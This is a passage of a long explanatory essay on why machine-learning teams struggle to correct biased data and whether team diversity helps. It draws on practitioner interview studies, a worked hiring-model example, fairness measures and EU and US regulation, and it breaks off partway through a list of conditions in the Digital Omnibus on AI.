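# Why Biased Data Is Hard to Correct, and Whether Team Composition Makes a Difference

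## The two claims and the terms they use

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. A dataset is biased when it systematically misrepresents people or outcomes, so that a model trained on it serves some groups worse. Practitioners, meaning anyone who helps build a machine-learning product or dataset, often know their data is biased and still leave it uncorrected. One common explanation is that practical obstacles in the work make the bias hard to correct. Another is that teams whose members are alike are worse at seeing and fixing it.

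Suppose a company wants a model to rank job applicants. It has records of 10,000 past applications, 8,000 from men and 2,000 from women. Each record lists the applicant's education, work history and whether they were hired. Suppose also that 30 per cent of each group could have done the job well, and that the managers hired all 2,400 capable men but only 300 of the 600 capable women.

The outcome column now has label bias, which is data bias in the recorded answers. It treats "hired" as if it meant "able", which is wrong for 300 women. A model that reproduces the record perfectly will pick women at half the rate of men. Its developers won't notice the problem if they test it on rows held back from the same record, because those rows have the same label bias.

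Sample selection bias arises when some people or cases are more likely than others to enter the dataset. If the company recruited mainly through staff referrals, people with no friends there never applied and are missing from the data. Trying to correct the data can introduce the same bias. If the company replaces the hiring decision with a better label, such as job performance after a year, it has ratings only for the people its managers hired, and the data excludes the 300 capable women they turned away.

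Under-representation means that a group has too few rows for a model to learn much about it. If 40 of the 10,000 applicants are deaf, a model could misclassify all of them and lose only 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. Sample selection bias is a common cause, though an unbiased sample also contains too few rows for a small minority.

Real datasets mix these faults. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, describes one example, Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of face images. Only 7 per cent of the images show Black people. The images came from the news media of the early 2000s, which mostly featured white men in positions of celebrity and power, so newsrooms had already done much of the selecting before the dataset was compiled. Adding images from a wider range of sources would help,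 but adding applications to the hiring record would not reduce its label bias, because ten times as many applications judged by the same managers would contain ten times as many wrong labels.

### Where a team can act

Mitigation is any step meant to remove or reduce an identified bias in the data, the model or the product. A team with the hiring record can try it in six places.

| Point of action | With the hiring record | Limit |
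|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | Advertise beyond staff referrals and add the new applicants | Slow, and the same managers may still supply the labels |
| Relabel | Pay annotators (people who assign labels to data) to judge old applications afresh, with names hidden | Annotators see only what the file holds, and have biases of their own |
| Reweight | Count the rows of hired women more heavily in training | Adds no new information about women |
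| Filter | Drop the rows from the most lopsided managers, or delete the column for sex | Leaves fewer rows, and the name of a women's college still gives an applicant's sex away |
| Change the model | Penalise gaps between men and women during training | Needs each applicant's sex, and may lower accuracy as measured on the record |
| Change the product | Use the ranking only to add names to a human shortlist, or abandon it | Leaves the data as it was |

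Technical work on fairness has focused on the data and the model. West and colleagues want more attention to the product, including an assessment of "whether certain systems should be designed at all".

To check whether a step has worked, teams use group fairness measures, which compare a model's results between groups. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) lists three common ones. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, meaning the share of people the model picks among those for whom "yes" is the right answer. Equalized odds compares error rates, so it also counts people the model picks wrongly.

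Whether the hiring model appears biased depends on the fairness measure chosen. The model picks 30 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women. Statistical parity exposes that gap, but not whether biased managers or a real difference in ability produced it. Equal opportunity, calculated from the record, shows no gap, because the model picks every man and every woman whom the record marks as hired. Equalized odds shows no gap either. Measured against true ability, the rates would be 100 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women, but the record doesn't include true ability. A measure that relies on biased labels inherits their bias. The measures can also conflict, as de Souza Santos and colleagues point out, so improving one may worsen another.

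All of these measures require splitting the results by a demographic attribute, a recorded characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability. If the attribute is missing, a team may try to infer it from a proxy, such as a name or postcode, or to collect it, though laws on sensitive data can restrict collection.

### Noticing, deciding and correcting

People who argue about biased data often speak of "addressing" it, which can mean three separate steps: noticing the bias, deciding to act on it, and correcting it with a method that works on the available data.

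According to West and colleagues, who cite a 2018 Reuters report, Amazon went through all three steps with its experimental hiring tool. The tool had learned from the company's past preferences, and it marked down applications that included the word "women's" or came from graduates of all-women's colleges. Amazon's engineers noticed this, decided to act, and set the system to treat such terms neutrally. They could not ensure that the tool was free of bias against women, and the company abandoned it. With Rekognition, its face-analysis service, Amazon stalled at an earlier step. Two researchers reported that the service did worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and Amazon initially disputed their research.

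Each step needs different resources. To notice a problem, a team needs a person who looks in the right place, or a fairness measure and data on the attribute it uses. Deciding what to do about it requires authority, time and money, and the person who noticed may have none of these. A team could therefore become much better at noticing problems and still ship the same product.

### The two claims

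The first claim, the obstacles claim, is that practical obstacles stop teams from correcting bias they already know about. Possible obstacles include missing demographic attributes, short deadlines, lack of authority and tools that do not fit the product. The second, the composition claim, is that homogeneous teams notice and correct less bias than mixed teams do. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025), a survey of practitioners, makes versions of both claims. It describes a gap between what respondents believe about diversity and what their organisations do, and lists homogeneous development teams among the factors that can build discrimination into a system.

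Both claims can be true, but obstacles to correcting bias would limit how much team composition can matter. If most known biases remain because nobody has the authority or the data to correct them, a team that notices more biases will mainly find more that it can't correct. Composition could matter a great deal if most biases remain because nobody noticed them. The claims also need different evidence. Studying a single team can reveal an obstacle, but testing the composition claim requires comparing at least two teams that differ in their members and little else.

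A team is homogeneous only with respect to a particular characteristic. Team composition covers demographic background, profession and experience, which vary separately. For example, a team of five men and five women who all trained as software engineers is mixed by sex but homogeneous by profession. De Souza Santos and colleagues distinguish social diversity (gender, age, race and ethnicity), informational diversity (education, technical knowledge and professional experience) and value diversity (beliefs, goals and guiding principles). In the hiring example, a woman whom a manager once passed over might distrust the outcome column because of her own experience, while a recruiter of either sex might distrust it after watching managers choose. Evidence that the recruiter helps would support professional diversity, but a company could learn little from it about whether to hire more women as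 engineers.

The composition claim reached a wide audience through essays and interviews. Kate Crawford, who later wrote *Discriminating Systems* with two others, published the opinion piece "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" in the *New York Times* in June 2016. At the end of 2017, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity wrote that bias was also "in our conferences and community". Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of the group Black in AI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that the field was in a diversity crisis; she had been one of six Black people among the 8,500 at its main conference two years before. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* included a section titled "Race, Gender and Power in AI", and *Discriminating Systems*, published in April 2019, used almost the same words as its subtitle.

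West and colleagues observe that people had mostly treated the industry's staffing and its products' biases as separate matters, and call them "two versions of the same problem". They report that women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook, 10 per cent at Google and 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences, and that 2.5 per cent of Google's workforce was Black. Their examples of biased products include the Amazon tool, search results that sexualised Black girls, and job advertisements that Facebook's system delivered along racial and gender lines. They argue that discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools sustain each other in a feedback loop. They conclude that neither can be corrected alone, and that trying to find and remove individual biases in a system is futile without asking whom the system benefits and whom it harms.

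This is at most suggestive evidence for the composition claim. The staffing figures describe whole companies and a whole field, while the cases describe single products, so they don't compare the team behind a biased product with a differently composed team behind a similar one. The Amazon case fits the obstacles claim at least as well, since the engineers saw the bias and could not remove it. West and colleagues, however, are arguing more about power than about head counts. They cite research in which women were penalized for promoting diversity at work. In their view, a team could add women, give them no say, and change nothing, which a study that only counts who is on a team would miss.

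Later writers have cited the report for more than it can support. Malik and colleagues cite it for the statement that diverse teams are better equipped to identify and address biases. A year later, De Souza Santos and colleagues found that little empirical work had examined how team diversity affects fairness in AI development.

### Official guidance

Regulators have adopted the composition claim in voluntary measures. Under *Article 95* of the EU AI Act, the EU's AI Office and the member states facilitate voluntary codes of conduct, which may include creating "inclusive and diverse development teams". In the United States, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for a team diverse in demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds to inform decisions about AI risk throughout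 a system's life. NIST's reason is that such a team shares ideas and assumptions more openly and so has more chances to notice problems.

US policy has since moved the other way. According to the law firm Venable (2026), an executive order of January 2025 required federal contractors and grantees to certify that they run no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to DEI from its framework, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). A further order, of 26 March 2026, adds a ban on "racially discriminatory DEI activities" to federal contracts. The definition, which the employers' association MRA quotes in *New Executive Order Directs Agency Relationships with Federal Contractors*, covers disparate treatment by race or ethnicity in areas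 such as hiring, promotion and contracting. It does not cover a contractor's choice to mix professions. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews and surveys are the most direct source on the obstacles to correcting biased data, because practitioners know what stopped them. They are weaker on the effect of team composition, because a practitioner can say that a colleague's background helped but has seldom watched a different team do the same job.

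Technical experiments on data deal with the last of the three steps. Researchers take a dataset with a known bias, apply a correction, and measure the model before and after. The results show whether a method works once a team has decided to use it, but not who would have made that decision. Formal models are mathematical arguments about when a mixed group finds or cancels more errors than a uniform one. They show what follows from their assumptions, but not how often real teams meet those assumptions.

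Experiments on people can isolate the effect of team composition if researchers assign participants to teams or tasks at random, but the tasks are usually short and artificial. Statistical comparisons of existing annotators and working teams are closer to ordinary work. However, a company that hires a mixed team may also be richer or more careful than one that does not, and either difference could explain a better product. Documented cases can trace one bias from the person who noticed it to the correction, if there was one. They over-represent bias that somebody caught, because unnoticed bias goes undocumented.

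## What product teams report when they try to correct biased data

Much of the evidence that teams face obstacles in correcting biased data comes from asking practitioners what stopped them. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, whose products included web search, chatbots, image captioning and automated essay scoring. They then surveyed practitioners anonymously to see how common the same problems were elsewhere, and analysed 267 responses.

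Academic researchers had mostly treated the dataset as fixed and looked for algorithms to offset its bias, but many of the interviewees' teams tried to improve the training data first. The survey results were similar, though many questions went only to people whose earlier answers made them relevant, so the percentages don't all refer to the full sample. Some 65 per cent of respondents had some control over how their team collected and selected data, and 58 per cent of those considered fairness when they did so. Only 21 per cent, about 56 people, belonged to teams that had tried to correct a fairness problem in a product. The most common remedy, reported by 73 per cent of those 56, was collecting more training data.

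More data does not correct biased labels, though. One team trained an essay-scoring model on marks from human scorers, and suspected that irrelevant features of the writing might influence those marks. An engineer wanted to test this with a hypothetical tool that would rewrite essays in another group's style without changing their content. The engineer would then mix the rewritten essays in with the others and see whether the marks changed.

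### Finding the problem

Teams often learned of serious bias from customer complaints or the press. A software engineer told Holstein and colleagues that after release "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Testing before release catches only some problems. A researcher on a chatbot team who ran user studies with 8 or 10 participants at a time knew they could not represent everybody. If a group makes up 5 per cent of users, a random sample of ten users will include nobody from it about 60 per cent of the time.

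Of the 63 per cent of respondents who saw the question, 49 per cent said their team had found a possible fairness problem. Most of the others (80 per cent) suspected that their products had undetected problems. About 82 respondents were on teams that had found a problem, while 56 were on teams that had tried to correct one. The difference is the survey's closest measure of known bias that teams left alone, but it is inexact because some respondents left the survey early.

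To look for bias before release, a team has to decide which groups to compare. A technical director said that most people start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that grades writing, it may matter more whether the writer is a native speaker. Of the 80 per cent of respondents who saw the question, 62 per cent said that help with identifying relevant groups would be very or extremely useful. Several teams held meetings to imagine everything that could go wrong, but they could list only the problems that the people present thought of. A few put fairness quizzes into job interviews, hoping to hire people who were good at spotting bias, a skill that candidates of any background might have.

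A team that knows which groups to compare may still lack the demographic data to compare them, a problem that dataset builders also report. A data scientist in automated hiring described how the team tried to estimate this information from a dataset that held only people's names and IP addresses, which give a rough location. They matched these against a database of names, then used a classifier to estimate how likely a person with a given name in a given region was to be of a particular sex or ethnicity. The tool was buggy, and they decided not to use it.

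Even random errors in a proxy matter. The hiring model picks 30 per cent of 8,000 men and 15 per cent of 2,000 women. If an estimator got the sex of one applicant in ten wrong, the group it labelled women would contain 1,800 women and 800 men, of whom the model picks about 20 per cent. The group it labelled men would contain 7,200 men and 200 women, of whom the model picks about 30 per cent. The measured gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 15. Interviewees worried about a worse case, in which the proxy is itself biased and the team has to audit it too.

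A few other teams tried using demographic data for whole regions or organisations, but soon gave up because they lacked the time and staff. Such data can also be misleading. A developer of tutoring software pointed out that a school's overall demographics are a poor guide to who uses the product if only gifted pupils use it.

### Finding the cause and the right amount of data

When a complaint arrives, the team has to work out whether it is a one-off. A manager on a translation product said that a hundred more examples of the same mistake would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to accept the problem and solve it. The team must then find the cause, which may be in the data, the model or one of several components. Interviewees described wasting significant time and money on dead ends. Of two teams that worked on image captions, one began by collecting data, while the other did so only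 as a last resort because of the cost. Among respondents whose teams had tried to correct a problem, 54 per cent said that better support in comparing remedies would be very or extremely useful.

A team that decides to collect data has to guess how much it needs. A product manager on the first captioning team described the method as "hope and trial and error", guided by the developers' experience with their models. A developer on the same team said that the first estimate was often wrong and that finding out could take two weeks, so three wrong guesses could take six weeks.

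The essay-scoring team didn't know which schools to collect essays from. To score African American students fairly, its model needed examples of their high-scoring essays, which were very rare in the data. The engineer wanted a way to choose schools without paying people to score every essay first.

### The celebrities nobody could recognise

The captioning team's developer also described a bias that the team knew about but found hard to correct. The system was used around the world, and many customers had complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries well but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures of the people it got wrong, but somebody has to check that a picture filed under a Taiwanese star's name shows that star. The developer would have recognised Beyoncé, but said of the Taiwanese star, "I actually don't know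 what they look like to go and fix that". Nobody else on the team could recognise all the missing celebrities either.

This example partly supports both claims. The team's composition did hold up the correction, since a colleague who had grown up in Taiwan could probably have checked the Taiwanese pictures. But customers had already revealed the bias, so the team's lack of knowledge hindered only the correction. The system also covered more countries than one team could represent. Holstein and colleagues conclude that recruiting more diverse teams may help with products released worldwide but won't be enough. They suggest that teams share test sets and bring in outside experts for particular tasks. Paying a few people in Taiwan to check the photographs would have supplied the missing knowledge without changing the team.

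### Side effects and patches

Fear of side effects put teams off correcting bias even when they had a method. The same developer said a change could improve the team's measurements but make the product worse in ways particular users noticed. A web-search team experimented with its image results for "CEO", which were mostly white men, and learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical for a company to "manipulate" results. Of the respondents who answered the question, 71 per cent wanted tools to predict how a correction would affect users. Holstein and colleagues don't say how many people saw this question, but they asked about corrections only if a respondent's team had already detected a problem.

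To limit the risk, several teams patched individual outputs without fixing the cause. The captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses, which the team traced to an imbalance in its training images. The team resolved the problem by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". This stopped the mislabelling, but it made the captions less specific for all doctors and nurses and left the training images imbalanced. Holstein and colleagues consider this a reasonable fix, since changing the product is sometimes the most effective option available. Some teams instead blocked particular outputs or stopped their systems from responding to certain inputs, but the blocking itself harmed some groups of users.

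### Time and reward

Most interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward fairness work, and they often did it in their own time. In the survey, 21 per cent of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36 per cent said "not at all".

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Practices in Industry*, interviewed 11 people at seven large technology companies who built recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or videos each user sees. Nine of them spent roughly 5 per cent of their working time on reducing bias, or two hours in a 40-hour week, and the other two spent up to 10 per cent. They took turns on call in case their model disrupted the service, but did not regard unfair results as that kind of emergency.

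Two hours a week is not much time, because these systems serve so many kinds of people. One practitioner spoke of "thousands of groups to consider". Two sexes, six age bands, ten ethnic groups and twenty regions already make 2,400 combinations, and many of them will have too little data for a reliable comparison. Seven of the 11 also said they had no access to sensitive information such as race and gender.

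Practitioners lacked time to work on bias partly because of priorities, including their own. Only two thought they should spend much more time on it. Seven said that more time would help but were neutral about spending it, and one remarked that the harm done by a former employer's platform was "not so 'bad'". Every company had a team of fairness specialists, but most interviewees could choose whether to act on its advice, whereas a refusal from the legal team was final. Yan and colleagues published the study in May 2025 but held the interviews in 2022, so it is weak evidence about how teams work now.

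### Whether the list still holds

Small organisations face the same obstacles with less money. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) reports on 17 interviews, mostly with people at start-ups but also at listed companies and in a city government. More varied data was again a very common remedy, and several interviewees had badly misjudged how much they would need. Two teams that worked with images found they had to vary the backgrounds as well as the subjects.

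Retraining was also risky. A pet-care start-up trained its model mostly on videos of dogs, and performance could drop unpredictably whenever it added new videos and retrained. A richer company can train several versions on the same data and keep the best, but this one could not afford to. It therefore put off adding varied data until users' needs required it, even though the delay could prolong any bias against rarer breeds. A shopping company similarly considered promoting a wider range of brands, but the additional brands' records were messy and costly to clean, so it kept to a small set of familiar ones.

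None of the 17 people Hopkins and Booth interviewed had an effective way to evaluate fairness. They also found that staff in small organisations generally had more individual power to make decisions than those in large companies. If so, that power is not enough to get bias corrected when money is lacking.

Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 practitioners, 13 of them in Australia, for *Navigating Fairness*, and data was still the main difficulty. Fourteen had trouble obtaining suitable datasets. Seventeen tried to balance their data through augmentation, which means altering existing examples or generating artificial ones. Augmentation is cheaper than collecting new data, but it can add a bias of its own. One team added artificial images to a set of photographs of people, and the model learned to tell the artificial images from the real ones. Deadlines were again a problem. One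 engineer said his team gets the model working first and looks at bias later, because stakeholders who don't get their product on time could hire someone else.

Pant and colleagues report an obstacle that is less prominent in the 2019 study. Ten of their 22 participants said they struggled to understand what bias or fairness meant, and others confused fairness with accuracy. One engineer said a fair model should be 100 per cent accurate. This is a harmless ideal, but it is useless as a test of fairness because a model with high overall accuracy can still fail on a small group, such as the deaf applicants in the hiring example.

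*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports the same confusion, based on 26 interviews about projects in 23 countries. One interviewee, a researcher, called a model fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent. At most three of the 26 interviewees used explicit fairness measures such as statistical parity, and 11 used no technique to promote fairness. Twelve reported problems with data.

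In that study, 16 of the 26 participants left fairness out of the decision altogether when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines, so they had not yet encountered the obstacles. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", and another said there was no trade-off to make because nobody had set a fairness requirement. Six others treated fairness as negotiable. One of them would deliver the product on time with known fairness issues and tell the supervisor or customer about them. Only four treated fairness as a core value, and some of those would extend a deadline for it.

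An engineer in Ecuador said that the team had used a dataset from the United States, and that the team's model kept making mistakes with Black people in Ecuador. The company set up its own team to create and label data, an expensive remedy that others said they could not afford. But the engineer also said that they did not measure fairness, because their big concern was performance. Without measuring fairness, they would have had trouble telling whether the new data had fixed the problem.

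Most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed for their 2019 study wanted to correct bias but ran into difficulties, while most of those Boufaied and colleagues interviewed worked where nobody had decided to correct it. Better tools for finding causes or estimating data needs would help the first group but would do little for the second until a customer or manager asked for a fair product.

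Responses to a survey of mitigation practices were more positive than these interviews. In *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, published in 2025, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues asked 155 practitioners to rate 28 practices from the research literature, such as balancing the data or adjusting a model's outputs. Respondents considered all of them relevant and rated those from the early stages of development as the most effective. They rated the effort required as average to high, and their own use of the practices as average.

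The high effort reported fits the claim about obstacles, but average use is hard to reconcile with the 11 of 26 who used no technique. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference. Engineers balance datasets for many reasons, so someone who sees "data balancing" on a list of fairness practices may tick it, while someone asked in an interview how they promote fairness may not think of it. The effectiveness ratings are also opinions, and a practitioner who never compared results between groups could not know whether a practice had reduced bias.

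### Who agreed to talk

The interview studies depend on volunteers, and the researchers found them in different ways.

| Study | Interviewees | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 35 | Contacts at large companies, referrals, and teams whose products the press had criticised for bias |
| Hopkins and Booth | 17 | Unsolicited emails, the researchers' own contacts, and referrals |
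| Pant and colleagues | 22 | Social media and professional contacts, with a gift card in the second round |
| Yan and colleagues | 11 | Social media, emails and referrals, with gift cards |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 | Five personal contacts and a LinkedIn post that did not mention fairness |

Three of the five studies used snowball recruitment, in which participants pass the invitation to people they know. This method reaches practitioners who would ignore a stranger's email, but it tends to collect people with similar jobs and views. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. Others declined to take part because they feared the press would learn which company they worked for. Three people volunteered when Pant and colleagues offered no payment, and the other 19 joined after being offered a voucher worth 50 Australian dollars.

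Boufaied and colleagues didn't mention fairness in their invitation, which avoided the most obvious bias and may be one reason they heard from so many people who gave fairness little thought. But their sample also differs from the 2019 sample in country, seniority and type of work, so the contrast between the two doesn't show that practitioners have become less interested. The counts in all these interviews, such as "14 of 22", show how many people brought up an obstacle, not how common it is.

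All of this evidence is also self-reported. Practitioners who left a known bias uncorrected may find it easier to blame a deadline than a lack of interest, and the researchers did not inspect the datasets. A bigger problem is that interviews miss bias the team never noticed, since nobody can describe the obstacles to correcting it. Interviews therefore tend to make failures to correct bias look more important than failures to notice it. This favours the claim about obstacles over the claim about team composition, because advocates of mixed teams expect them to help most with noticing bias.

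### Building on someone else's model

Most of these accounts concern models that a team trains on data it can inspect. A team can instead build its product on a language model that another company has trained on very large amounts of text. If that company keeps the text private, the team cannot add to it, relabel it, reweight it or filter it. The team can only train the model further on its own examples, if the company allows it, or change the model's instructions and the product around it.

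Small firms had run into a version of this problem by 2021. The head of analytics at a real-estate company told Hopkins and Booth that the company had stopped using other firms' proprietary models because those models were hard to inspect when something went wrong. An engineer in Nepal complained to Pant and colleagues that small companies had no access to the data behind language models.

The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues include only a few remarks on this subject, all made before 2026. An engineer who had worked in banking and telecommunications said that language models "always show unfairness" and that their behaviour was the main challenge in checking for it. A chatbot developer tested the same query for Christians and Muslims, and considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal. Because the chatbot behaved differently when the wording changed, the developer rephrased each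 query many times and kept the versions that made it least sensitive to attributes such as religion. That may work if the team writes the queries itself, but if customers type their own, equal results on the chosen wording are only weak evidence that customers will get equal answers.

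## What dataset builders report, and the shortage of demographic data

Product teams often train or test their models on datasets that somebody else built, and they inherit any bias left in the data. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues held 30 interviews with dataset builders from universities and companies about the difficulties they faced. The interviews took place between November 2023 and March 2024. Each builder had worked on at least one dataset of images, text or both that was meant to be fair, so their accounts show what remains difficult even for people who have decided to deal with bias.

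The interviewees defined fairness themselves, and Zhao and colleagues grouped their definitions into three kinds. A dataset is fair in composition if it represents a wide range of people, places or languages. It is fair in process if the people who supply and label the data receive decent pay and the builders get credit for their work. It is fair in release if others can obtain it and see how the builders made it. Only composition concerns data bias directly, but all three come out of the same budget, so better pay, for instance, means fewer images.

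### From planning to broken links

Dataset builders' difficulties began at the planning stage, when they had to choose between careful scope and large scale. One interviewee preferred small datasets for particular uses, because no single dataset could suit a region as varied as South Asia. Another doubted that anybody would train a model on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Nobody can check billions of images by hand, so some builders turned to small datasets for testing models instead. A test set can expose a bias, but developers still need other data to correct it through training.

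Builders then had to choose categories. One sorted images by place, with categories for the United States and Asia, and admitted that neither was homogeneous. Another wanted much finer categories but lacked the data and time. Coarse categories can hide gaps. For example, a dataset with 5,000 pictures from Japan and none from Nepal would appear to cover Asia well.

An interviewee who gathered images from the web found plenty from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Dataset builders can pay people there to take photographs, but they may have to supply smartphones and hire local staff. Interviewees also doubted that artificial images could fill the gap, because image generators are trained on the same unbalanced data.

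Dataset builders had trouble finding the right annotators to label their data. One interviewee offered $75 or $100 an hour and still had difficulty recruiting medical experts to label radiology scans. Another wanted annotators with a range of backgrounds and beliefs, but said that in some countries it might be illegal to ask about them. Many builders hire annotators through vendors, which supply data and workers but may refuse to disclose who the workers are or where they live. One vendor kept its exact pay rates confidential. Without this information, a builder can't check whether the annotators have varied backgrounds or are fairly paid.

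Standard quality checks could undo some of this effort. Builders usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which discards the minority's view even when the builder recruited a mixed group to capture it. One interviewee said that filters meant to remove poor text also removed African-American vernacular. Another had built a geographically varied dataset but could not test it because no comparable dataset existed.

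A finished dataset can become biased again. To avoid breaking copyright law, some builders stored links to images instead of the images, and the links later broke. Suppose a dataset links to 9,000 images from North America and 1,000 from Africa. If 10 per cent of the North American links and 30 per cent of the African ones stop working, Africa's share falls from 10 to about 8 per cent, although nobody has changed the dataset. The builder has to notice this and find replacements, often after the funding has run out.

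### Credit, money and legal advice

Zhao and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to the conditions in which builders work. Researchers in machine learning get more credit for a new model than for a new dataset, and few publication venues give priority to datasets. Reviewers may also read low agreement between annotators as a sign of poor data. Much of the guidance on building fair datasets appeared at conferences that machine-learning researchers rarely follow, and one interviewee could not remember coming across any.

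Fairness therefore depended heavily on individuals who cared about it. One interviewee had never heard anyone on the team say that a dataset had to be fair. This gives some indirect support to the claim that team composition matters, since adding one committed person could lead a team to consider fairness. But commitment is not a demographic characteristic. Zhao and colleagues also report that committed people often got no recognition and that their commitment could slow their research.

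Interviewees were short of money at every stage. They found it hard to persuade funders that a fair dataset was worth thousands of dollars more than a convenient one, and even harder to get money for maintenance. One described arguing with clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1 per cent of customers if the product worked for the other 99 per cent.

Legal problems could also waste finished work. One interviewee helped build a clinical dataset, then learned that French privacy law prevented its release. Another hired an intellectual-property lawyer to find out what the team could store, an expense many academic groups could not afford.

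Zhao and colleagues don't give counts for most of these obstacles, and their interviewees came mainly from North America and Europe. People who build datasets in Africa, for example, may have less trouble finding African images and more trouble with money.

### Creators of widely used datasets

In earlier interviews for *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Kate Crawford, who also co-wrote *Discriminating Systems*, spoke to 18 dataset creators between July and September 2022. These creators had not necessarily set out to make a fair dataset. Orr and Crawford mainly sought the creators of the most cited datasets and of the datasets behind large commercial models, and 38 per cent of the people they contacted agreed to talk. Twelve of the 18 had worked at universities when they built their datasets.

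Their complaints closely match those in the later study: too little money, little respect for data work and no real guidelines. Because the two studies chose their interviewees differently, the overlap suggests that these obstacles affect dataset work in general, not only unusually ambitious projects.

One of the 18, Stephen Gould, described a dataset that his team released knowing it was biased. The team filmed people assembling IKEA furniture so that models could learn to recognise body positions and actions. Most participants were students from the team's own computer science department. They were mostly in their early twenties, and only a quarter were women. The team had tried to recruit more women but did not have the resources to continue. It found that an existing program for estimating body positions did worse on the women in the finished dataset. The team suspected that this was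 due to differences in clothing, including the headscarves that some Iranian participants wore.

The IKEA case fits the claim that practical obstacles keep teams from correcting biased data, because the team noticed the imbalance, tried to correct it and ran out of resources. It also shows how a homogeneous workplace can bias data even when the team notices the problem. Researchers with small budgets film whoever is nearby, so if their department has few women, their dataset will too. Money to recruit outside the department would have corrected this without any change to the team.

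Creators also had a reason to keep quiet about known bias. Amir Zamir, who worked on two video and image datasets, said that authors who describe a dataset's flaws in detail face more rejections because reviewers copy those descriptions into their reviews. The next team to use the dataset may then have to rediscover a problem its creators had already found.

Some dataset creators published links to photographs for reasons of consent, not copyright. When people delete their own photographs from a website, they also remove them from the dataset. This gives them some control over their data, but each deletion changes who is in the dataset.

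### Why teams lack demographic data

To check whether the hiring model treats ethnic groups equally, the company would need to know the ethnicity of at least a sample of applicants. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations about how they handled this problem. Nearly all said that getting access to demographic data was a major barrier. Companies that collected their own data almost always had gender and age, but few outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had race. Most therefore did not test for racial bias.

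A team that wants to collect demographic data first has to convince the company's lawyers. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, but their legal and privacy teams mainly followed ideas from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, including the principle that a company should collect no more personal data than it needs. Requests often failed at this point. The best evidence that a team needs the data would be a measured bias, but the team can't measure the bias without the data.

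Lawyers also worried that if a company measured a racial gap and had no plan for closing it, the measurement could become evidence in a lawsuit. Several interviewees said it was often easier not to collect the data.

Even when lawyers allow a company to collect demographic data, people have to be willing to give it. One social media team that wanted to make its search results more diverse asked users whether they would share more about themselves. The users refused, and wondered what the company would stop showing them. In US finance, optional surveys had very low response rates. A low response rate can also introduce sample selection bias into the audit, if the people who distrust a company most are the least likely to answer.

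The demographic data that teams do collect can be hard to interpret. One platform recorded some users' gender as "unknown", which covered both people who had never answered and people who had declined to. Finer categories describe people better but create more groups to compare, and makers of recommender systems already had thousands. Teams therefore tended to study whichever demographics they had data on. An interviewee in telecommunications said that gender took priority "because we can do something about that".

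The shortage of demographic data thus makes bias harder to notice as well as harder to correct. It also means that team composition can matter more. Any programmer can find a racial gap with a few lines of code if the company has complete data, but a company without it depends on complaints or on somebody who recognises the problem. Some of the practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed used written feedback from clients and users to decide which groups to look at.

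In healthcare, where staff need demographic data to treat patients, interviewees had fewer of these problems. One described a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. Because the records included language, the organisation could investigate, and found that part of the cause was a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis. A team that had deleted the language column to avoid discrimination would have missed this.

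### What EU law allows

*EU digital laws*, a comparison of the GDPR and the AI Act, explains that the GDPR bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, which is one reason Andrus and colleagues found data on them so much more often than data on race. The hiring company could compare men and women without relying on an exception, but it would need one to compare ethnic groups, or deaf and hearing applicants.

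Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act supplied an exception only for providers (the companies that develop a system) of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

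The conditions are strict. The processing must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, and the hiring company would have to meet six further requirements:

- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- place technical limits on reuse and protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- control and document who has access;
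- keep the data from all other parties;
- delete it after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner;
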